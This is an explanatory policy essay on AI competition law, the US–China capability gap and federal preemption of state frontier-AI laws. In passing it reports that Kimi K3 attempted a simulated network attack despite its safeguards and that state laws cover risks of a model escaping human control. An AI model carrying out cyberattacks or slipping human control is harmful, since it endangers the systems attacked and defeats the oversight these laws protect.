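Building a leading AI model has become more expensive, even as matching the previous year's best model gets cheaper. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in April 2024 that training a leading model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. These trends favor competition in ordinary uses, such as summarizing documents, more than competition to build the most advanced models. Falling prices for customers are also reassuring if they come from lower costs. If investors are subsidizing the lower prices, they could rise again once weaker labs have left the market.

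The index can also understate competition from open-weight models. Anyone can download one for free, so it may have almost no share of sales and still limit what closed labs can charge. China's Kimi K3 could hold down American prices, though businesses still need chips to run it, and some won't use a Chinese model.

Other omissions make the market look more competitive than it is. The index treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated, for example, although Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

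### What the FTC learned about the partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It used a legal power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of an offense. When its staff published the results a year later, they included these sums from public reporting:

| Partnership | Invested in the lab | Lab's promised spending on the partner's cloud |
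| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money comes back to the investor, which the FTC staff called "circular spending". Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. The arrangement lowers the cloud company's risk, and one cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. But a lab that has committed to spend billions with one cloud company has less to spend with another, which can keep it from switching even without an exclusive contract. OpenAI also had an exclusive contract, and had used Microsoft as its only cloud provider since 2019.

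Some partnership terms affected how labs sold their models. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud, and it could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. Cloud companies also got access to the labs' technology. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" to becoming a major model developer, which would put it in competition with the lab it was funding.

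In return, the labs got the enormous computing power they needed, some of it at much larger discounts than the cloud companies advertised. This supports Barnett's view that the partnerships are a sensible division of labor, in which technology giants supply money and data centers and labs supply ideas. Without such a deal, a lab might have had to sell itself outright or stop training frontier models. Barnett also stresses that labs usually work with several platforms. That was true of Anthropic, which worked with both Amazon and Google, but much less true of OpenAI during its years with Microsoft.

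The FTC staff did not decide whether any of this was illegal. The last part of their study lists things to watch, such as a cloud company denying computing power to its partner's rivals. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented from that part. He told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about the industry. He also thought AI might be the biggest challenge large technology companies had faced since becoming dominant.

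By January 2026 neither agency had challenged an AI partnership, according to the law firm WSGR. British regulators had examined Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic and closed both inquiries.

### AI in the Google search case

The most important court ruling on competition in AI so far came from a case whose original complaint did not mention AI. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over the deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and in 2024 the court found that Google had illegally monopolized search. The judge discussed AI at some length but concluded that it was not yet ready to replace ordinary search engines, according to WSGR. At the 2025 hearing on remedies, the government's first witness presented generative AI as a new threat to Google.

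In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, and to supply them with search results. This could help AI companies a good deal, because a chatbot needs a good index of the web to answer questions about today's news, and Google spent years building its index with data it gained partly through illegal conduct. The judge also ruled that Google could not use "the same anticompetitive playbook" in generative AI.

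But AI also helped Google. The court refused the government's request for harsher remedies, including a forced sale of the Chrome browser, partly because chatbots were already giving people an alternative to Google's search engine. Slater celebrated the data sharing as the foundation for a more competitive AI industry. WSGR, which represents technology companies, put more weight on the court's caution about predicting a fast-changing market. Both descriptions fit the ruling, but the caution may matter more in the next case, because a company that has broken the law can now cite AI as a reason for a court to impose lighter remedies.

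### Inquiries into Nvidia, Arm and Microsoft

The Justice Department began investigating Nvidia under Biden and has continued under Trump. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips. One question is whether Nvidia offered customers larger allotments of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up, according to a Chinese-language summary of the Reuters story (鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*). This practice, which lawyers call tying, is most powerful when chips are scarce, because a cloud company that buys its networking equipment elsewhere might wait longer for the chips it needs.

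In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models and data, for $12.9 billion. The department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm its rivals. Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million a year, according to Bologa, so the price is roughly 86 times annual revenue. A company that small barely affects a concentration index based on sales, so the case against the deal would have to rest on Hugging Face's position between developers and chipmakers.

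Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and to support other companies' chips. Outsiders could easily tell if Nvidia closed the site, but it would be harder to tell if Hugging Face became slightly slower to support a new AMD chip. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, which leaves the department some time to decide. The department has also reviewed Nvidia's purchases of two software companies, SchedMD and Run:ai.

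The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, whose basic designs are used in many of the world's processors. Arm licenses those designs to companies that make data center chips and now competes with some of them, so it could be tempted to give its own chips better terms.

The FTC also opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud and software licensing, according to press reports. A common complaint is that customers pay more to run Microsoft's software on a competitor's cloud than on Microsoft's Azure. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, October 2026) reported a survey in which US technology managers said they stayed with Azure largely to avoid such costs. This matters for AI because a company that keeps its data on Azure will find it easiest to use the models there. The survey shows that customers are unhappy, but the FTC would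 still have to prove that the fees shut out competitors.

In November 2025 the Justice Department settled an older case involving AI, against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may no longer use competitors' sensitive data when it calculates a recommendation, but it may train its models on private data from the past. WSGR noted that the states that had joined the suit did not sign the settlement.

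Officials' main concern in 2026 has been the supply of inputs AI labs need. Ferguson said in August that he worried most about chips, electricity and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze the labs or a company could gain control of a bottleneck through acquisitions. Law360's *FTC Focus* column (2026) adds training data and skilled workers.

### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

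Companies must notify the government before completing many large mergers, so that the agencies can object in time. Since 2024 large technology companies have often hired an AI start-up's leaders, paid to license its technology and left the rest of the company in place, instead of buying the start-up outright. In 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI.

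Larger deals followed in 2025. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run a new AI unit. A month later Google paid $2.4 billion to hire the leaders of Windsurf, a coding start-up. OpenAI had tried to buy Windsurf but gave up over concerns that its agreements would give Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had become an obstacle to its growth, which bears out one of the worries about partnerships.

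These deals are hard to challenge because the buyer avoids taking control of the start-up and usually takes a non-exclusive license, so the start-up can in theory still sell its technology to others. Employees are also free to change jobs, and a rule against leaving would hurt workers and probably innovation. Yet a start-up that has lost its founders and best engineers is rarely much of a competitor. WSGR, which represented Scale AI, accepts that the agencies have the authority to challenge such deals, and Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has expressed concern about them.

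In a $20 billion deal, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives. By September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had chosen that structure to avoid a merger review. The deal may become a test case, and a successful challenge would show other companies that they can't escape antitrust law just by leaving part of a start-up out of a deal.

### The national-champion defense

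Some technology companies argue that the government should not weaken them while the country is competing with China. In April 2025, soon after taking office, Slater said that companies were presenting themselves as "quasi national champions", too important to national security to face antitrust cases, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025). The most plausible version of the argument is that if a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, a country needs companies large enough to pay for it, and breaking one up could leave it with fewer serious labs.

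Slater replied that antitrust law has no such defense, and that accepting one would amount to exempting the companies from the law. She also said that the government had kept enforcing antitrust law during the Second World War. That is only partly true, since Franklin Roosevelt agreed in 1942 to postpone cases that the military thought would slow war production. Her better example was AT&T, which argued in the 1980s that breaking up its telephone monopoly would hurt the country in the Cold War. The Justice Department went ahead, and Slater credited the breakup with the rise of the wireless industry. The breakup clearly did not make the United States lose the Cold War, but it is hard to say how much of the wireless industry would have developed without it.

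Slater also argued that companies do better when they have to compete, so enforcement helps the country win the AI race. She preferred antitrust cases to regulation, which she thought protects large companies because small ones can't afford to comply. The scale argument is a weak reply to hers, because antitrust law lets a company grow to any size by making better products, and most of the conduct under investigation, such as tying chips to networking equipment, does nothing to help the United States train a better model.

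Barnett opposes most intervention without relying on the idea of national champions. He compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and argues that technology leaders often lose their position without government intervention. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable until the iPhone and Android appeared. But Google's monopoly in search lasted more than a decade, and a court found that illegal conduct had helped to preserve it. If Barnett is right that AI companies face strong competition, the country is less likely to depend on any one of them.

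Omeed Assefi, who replaced Slater as acting head of the division, has tried to keep both goals. In April 2026 he said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" while his division cracked down on unlawful collaboration between companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was open to "creative solutions" when companies invoked national security, but did not explain what those might be. Slater's answer was clearer, but she held the job for less than a year. Semafor reported that she was forced out after lobbyists close to Trump's movement pressed her to drop a case against the ticket seller Live Nation.

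Officials can also accept the national-champion argument without a court ruling, by bringing fewer cases. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC is to review its investigations and past orders for anything that unduly burdens AI innovation. The Justice Department declined to comment on Nvidia and Hugging Face but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. That is an odd statement for an antitrust enforcer to volunteer about a company it is investigating, but it doesn't show that the department has decided to allow the deal.

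States limit how far such leniency can go. After the Justice Department settled with Live Nation, a group of states continued the case, and in April 2026 a jury found that the company had violated antitrust law. States could also continue a case against an AI company after a federal settlement.

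## Would regulation cost the United States its lead over China?

In July 2026, the day after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the White House technology adviser David Sacks warned that the United States risked losing the AI race. Sacks, who also invests in AI, used the model's success to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market advocacy group, had earlier told the White House that state AI rules make American companies compete "with one arm tied behind their backs".

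This argument against regulation holds only if all four of its claims are true: rules raise costs or delay models, the delay is long compared with the American lead, Chinese developers face no similar delay, and losing the lead would make the United States less secure.

### What compliance costs

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's evidence on costs was an estimate by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025). It covers AB 1018, a California bill on automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Rinehart gave the bill's text to four chatbots, asked how many hours of work it would require, and multiplied their answers by hourly wages. Most results were between $2 million and $6 million per company over ten years, but they ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. The total for the whole economy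 could reach trillions of dollars even if only 5% of businesses had to comply. Rinehart warned that his method counts too many companies, so the economy-wide total deserves little weight.

AB 1018 would mainly affect banks, hospitals and employers that use AI, but Rinehart has also published figures on two proposals aimed at frontier labs. For New York's RAISE Act, rough chatbot estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. For a federal reporting rule proposed under Biden, the Commerce Department expected 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called that far too low, and one rough chatbot estimate was 1,140 hours. Official estimates of this kind are often poor. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) cites a review by Congress's auditors that found one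 estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

Even the highest of these guesses is tiny beside the cost of training a frontier model. At $250 an hour, the top rate any chatbot used for the California bill, first-year work on the RAISE Act would cost

2,810 × $250 ≈ $700,000.

Dario Amodei forecast that training a leading model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, so the paperwork would add about 0.014% to the lower figure. An earlier text of the act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. For a company just over that threshold, the paperwork would cost 0.7% of that spending. New York later changed the act to follow California's law more closely, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*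 (2026) explains, so Rinehart's estimate of the hours required is only a rough guide to the final version.

These figures don't include the cost of outside testing and better security, or the sales a company loses while it waits for approval to release a model. If safety rules made the United States lose its lead, they would probably do so by delaying or blocking a release.

### The European comparison

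Opponents of regulation often point to Europe, which has strict digital laws and few large technology companies. The best-known evidence concerns the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. It subtracts the American change from the European one to remove swings that affected both places, such as a worldwide boom. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

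Those effects are large, but the comparison can exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moved money from Berlin to Boston, European deals would fall while American deals rose, and the method would count both changes. The data also cover only the first few months, when nobody knew how strictly officials would enforce the law.

The GDPR results are a better guide to a broad bill like AB 1018 than to a law on testing frontier models. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including very small ones, while a frontier safety law would cover a handful of labs that raise billions of dollars at a time. Investors who disliked such a law also could not easily move their money to China, because the United States already restricts investment in Chinese AI companies.

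In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford argues that digital regulation explains little of Europe's lag. She blames the many national markets with different languages and laws, a smaller supply of venture capital, harsh bankruptcy rules that discourage founders from taking risks, and Europe's weaker record than the United States in attracting talented immigrants. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant years before the GDPR. Her argument is compatible with the venture study, because a law can reduce investment without being the main reason a continent is behind. It is also compatible with the view that Europe's other handicaps made the added burden of regulation harder to bear.

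European governments have also started to worry about what they could lose by regulating AI. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### How large is the American lead?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the newest measurement. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on a general index of AI ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

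The 93-day figure depends partly on the date of measurement. The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights, and it grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time. According to The Next Web, Moonshot had launched the model on 23 October, before it released the weights. Counting from the launch, China was 52 days behind. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

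Other measurements from 2026 mostly put the gap at four to eight months. They include two sets of results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and a government test described in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

| Date | What was compared | Gap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, in tests by the US government's CAISI | About 8 months | The Decoder |
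| May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, on a general index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, by the length of task they can finish | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, at hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, on a general index | 93 days | Raschka |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. CAISI's tests likewise rated DeepSeek V4 Pro lower than DeepSeek's own report did.

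In July, the gap between American and Chinese models was particularly wide in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These results were preliminary and may already be out of date, since The Next Web reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test where its predecessor had scored 33%.

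Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States. Among open-weight models, China is ahead. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, almost three months further back than K3.1 Pro. The figures also leave out unreleased models, so they can't show how far ahead the American labs are when those models are counted.

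Test scores also don't show how many people a company can serve. DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

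Gaps in scores are even harder to interpret, because they don't show how long China would need to catch up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, a record low. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro is about 8% below Fable 5.2.

Observers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China "has caught up", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The evidence suggests a US lead of three to eight months, probably closer to three on general tests and closer to eight on private ones.

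### How much of the lead would a delay use up?

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Suppose that a lab waited the full 30 days after it was otherwise ready to release, and that Chinese labs lost no time at all. On Raschka's measure, the lead would shrink to

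93 − 30 = 63 days.

If a review delayed every American model by 30 days, the lead would shrink by about a third, to 63 days. This loss would happen only once, as long as the labs kept working on the next model during the review. A rule that slowed research would do more damage. If American progress slowed by 10%, the lead would shrink by about 36 days every year and disappear in about two and a half years.

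A 30-day review would probably shorten the US lead by less than a third. Developers already test their models before release, and the government can conduct its review at the same time. A lab can also use a finished model internally to write code and run experiments during the review.

Delaying the release of American models might slow Chinese labs as well. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Chinese labs learn partly from the outputs of American models, they can't learn from a new one until they can use it. But American businesses would have to wait for it too, and the developer would lose revenue that might have paid for its next model.

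If the review of a new American model lasted more than three months, the best model available to the public could be a Chinese one. People who fear this have good reason to want a firm deadline, but a deadline would answer much of the objection to testing.

### What China requires of its developers

In some respects, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required companies to use lawful training data and to keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering it to the public. By March 2025, 346 services had done so.

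A 2024 technical standard explains how to prepare for the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. It must also answer at least 95% of a set of permitted questions, some about sensitive subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

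These rules can delay a launch. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators approved it. The wait of more than five months was longer than Raschka's estimate of the current American lead, though Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the product.

China's rules restrict frontier research less because they apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and a company's internal use. A lab can train a model, use it to build the next one and offer it abroad without going through the same process. The required tests also concentrate on a model's output, while American proposals focus on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Chinese authorities have published guidance on the risk of AI escaping human control, but it is not binding.

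On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If those standards include tests before release, Chinese developers could face delays like the ones American companies fear, but so far China has only promised to legislate.

Some Chinese developers already accept lower performance for the sake of safety. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

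The claim that China faces no similar delay is false for consumer products and mostly true for frontier research. A shortage of computing power probably holds Chinese labs back more than any of these rules. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* and Anthropic both describe that shortage as a constraint. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs stay close to US labs through distillation and loopholes in US export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limits on its Chinese rivals, but the figures on supercomputers support its point about computing power.

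### What a few months are worth

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI may soon become the main source of military and economic power. He writes that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. But the US lead in these measurements is three to eight months, which is too short to create such a mismatch. A short lead would matter more if AI sped up AI research so much that the leading country kept pulling away. That is possible, but the recent measurements don't show it happening.

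A country's power also depends on how widely it uses AI. China's national programs aim to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, according to Brookings. A country could gain more from using a good model everywhere than from owning the best one. If so, laws that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI, as Rinehart fears AB 1018 would, could do more harm than laws that require a few labs to run tests.

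The clearest security benefit of the US lead is in defending computer systems. When a new model can find flaws that older ones missed, defenders have time to fix them before rivals catch up. Defenders need this time because models behind the frontier can already do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

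Early government access to a model can help defenders use the time before its release. Trump's June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Delaying a release by a month to fix flaws may protect the country more than selling the model a month earlier.

### Could weak rules lose the lead sooner?

Supporters of regulation argue that the United States could lose its lead faster through theft, an accident or a public backlash than through regulation. Theft is the most direct threat, because a spy who copied the weights of an unreleased American model could give a Chinese lab more than the gap between the two countries' public models in a single day. Amodei wants the law to require strong protection for model weights and regular tests of whether a lab's systems can be broken into. Labs already have reason to guard their weights, but a theft would also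 harm national security, and a company has little reason to pay to prevent harm to everyone else. Security rules also need not delay a release, so the argument that regulation would slow the United States in the race applies less to them than to licensing.

It's harder to predict how an AI accident would affect the US lead. Nuclear power is the usual cautionary example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators did not approve construction of a new reactor until 2012. But utilities had begun canceling reactors before the accident because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so the accident explains only part of the decline. AI companies also depend on public consent because they need land and power for data centers, and a frightened public could elect politicians who would impose much harsher rules.

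The main reply is that rules may fail to prevent any of this. Amodei wants binding tests but concedes much of the point. He says Anthropic has seen the problem in its own voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements can omit some of the biggest risks and lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little. Congress might need years to fix such a flaw in a law, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy quickly.

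Tests before release also do not prevent distillation, because a Chinese lab can train on the outputs of a safe model as easily as on those of a dangerous one. Just Security describes a disclosure that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and disguised their access by routing it through other companies. To stop this, American labs need to monitor their customers better.

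American rules also don't apply to models that Chinese companies release themselves. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated network attack, which it completed in one of ten tries. Anyone can now download the model's weights, and no American testing law could have prevented their release.

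## Should Washington override state AI laws?

Congress can override state AI laws, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. It dropped two attempts to do so in 2025, and by early December 2026 it had still not passed a law overriding them. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois enacted rules for frontier models, and the White House tried to discourage state regulation through lawsuits and funding conditions.

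### Two failed attempts in Congress

On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium chose a budget bill because senators cannot filibuster one. But Senate rules bar provisions in such bills that have little to do with the budget, so Republican senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

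The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. State lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors had also campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter, five-year version, but abandoned it and proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium entirely. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because the moratorium was going to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and even its main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

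Supporters tried again in November with the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. This time Trump backed them publicly. In response, 36 attorneys general signed a letter of opposition, according to their national association's announcement, NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). They cited scams and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways", and warned that a ban could keep states from responding quickly to new dangers, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported. Congress deleted the language in December, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

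### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December, Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It created a litigation task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and set out possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". These limits mainly targeted leftover money from a $42 billion broadband program. The White House had been considering this approach for months. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the AI Action Plan had already recommended weighing a state's "AI regulatory climate" in funding decisions.

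An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal statute. Congress has passed no general AI law, so state AI laws have few federal statutes to conflict with. The government can argue that a state is regulating business across the whole country, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from farms that keep sows in very small pens, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. A company could also argue that forcing it to publish safety information violates its right to free speech.

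The funding conditions have a similar weakness. Congress controls federal spending, and the Supreme Court requires it to state the conditions of a grant clearly, so an agency can't freely add an AI condition to a broadband program. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is probably right legally, but the order could still deter states that badly need broadband money from passing AI bills.

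The best-documented court case so far concerns a narrower kind of law, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of software to make fake nude images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over the ban, and the Justice Department backed the company in August 2026. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without suing the state.

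Colorado's law against discrimination by AI in housing, jobs and education also led to a court fight, according to Addicting Info's unsigned explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that a federal proposal criticized the same law in July 2026, after Colorado had repealed it. The federal government had not challenged the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws by August, and *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm KPMG, described it as unclear whether it would.

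### What the White House and the House sponsors proposed

The framework the White House sent Congress on 20 March 2026 would override both existing and future state laws on AI development. CSIS describes the intended federal rules as "light-touch".

Much would depend on how a court separated AI development from AI use. If a state required chatbots to respond safely to people who mention suicide, it would say it was regulating a product sold to its residents. But a developer that had to retrain its model to comply could argue that the state was regulating development and that federal law overrode the rule.

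The House draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June offered states more than the 2025 moratorium had. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in return, bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could then legislate again unless Congress extended the ban.

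Check My Ads, an advocacy group, objected in a letter to congressional leaders that preemption can deter states from enforcing their laws even if companies never win in court. A state attorney general with a small budget "will think twice before bringing a case" if a rich company can spend years arguing that federal law forbids it. The group approved of parts of the draft, such as letting CAISI, the federal office that tests models, write rules on audits. Its concern about deterrence is reasonable for a phrase as vague as "targeting the development", but Congress could fix much of the problem with clearer wording. According to the group, supporters presented the draft mainly as a replacement for the California, New York and Illinois laws. A bill that named those three laws would leave companies much less to argue about.

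### What the state frontier laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so a start-up with less revenue that trained such a model would have lighter duties.

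A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits largely on its own, or from a model escaping human control. The developer must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, which the public may not know about.

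SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework. The state can punish a company for failing to publish it, breaking it or lying about it, but has no power to approve a model before release.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original law identified large developers by their use of computing power, while the new version uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York law gives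 companies less time to report incidents than California's, but it lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in mid-2026. It is the only one of the three that requires independent audits. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations of models but removed the requirement before their bills became law, according to CSIS.

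| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

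These penalties are small for the companies they cover. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

of a year's revenue, and the leading labs earn far more than that. Several violations could add up, but a company that was tempted to hide an incident would probably worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits than about the fine.

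### How large is the patchwork?

The most common argument for preemption is that fifty states will write fifty sets of rules. A large company can hire lawyers in every state, while a start-up may have to stay out of some of them. Advocates often cite the number of AI bills introduced in state legislatures, which exceeded 1,500 in 2026. But most bills fail, and many that pass concern deepfakes, hiring software or children's chatbots.

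Only three states had enacted laws specifically on the safety of frontier models by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies listed similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but neither had passed when its analysis ended in June.

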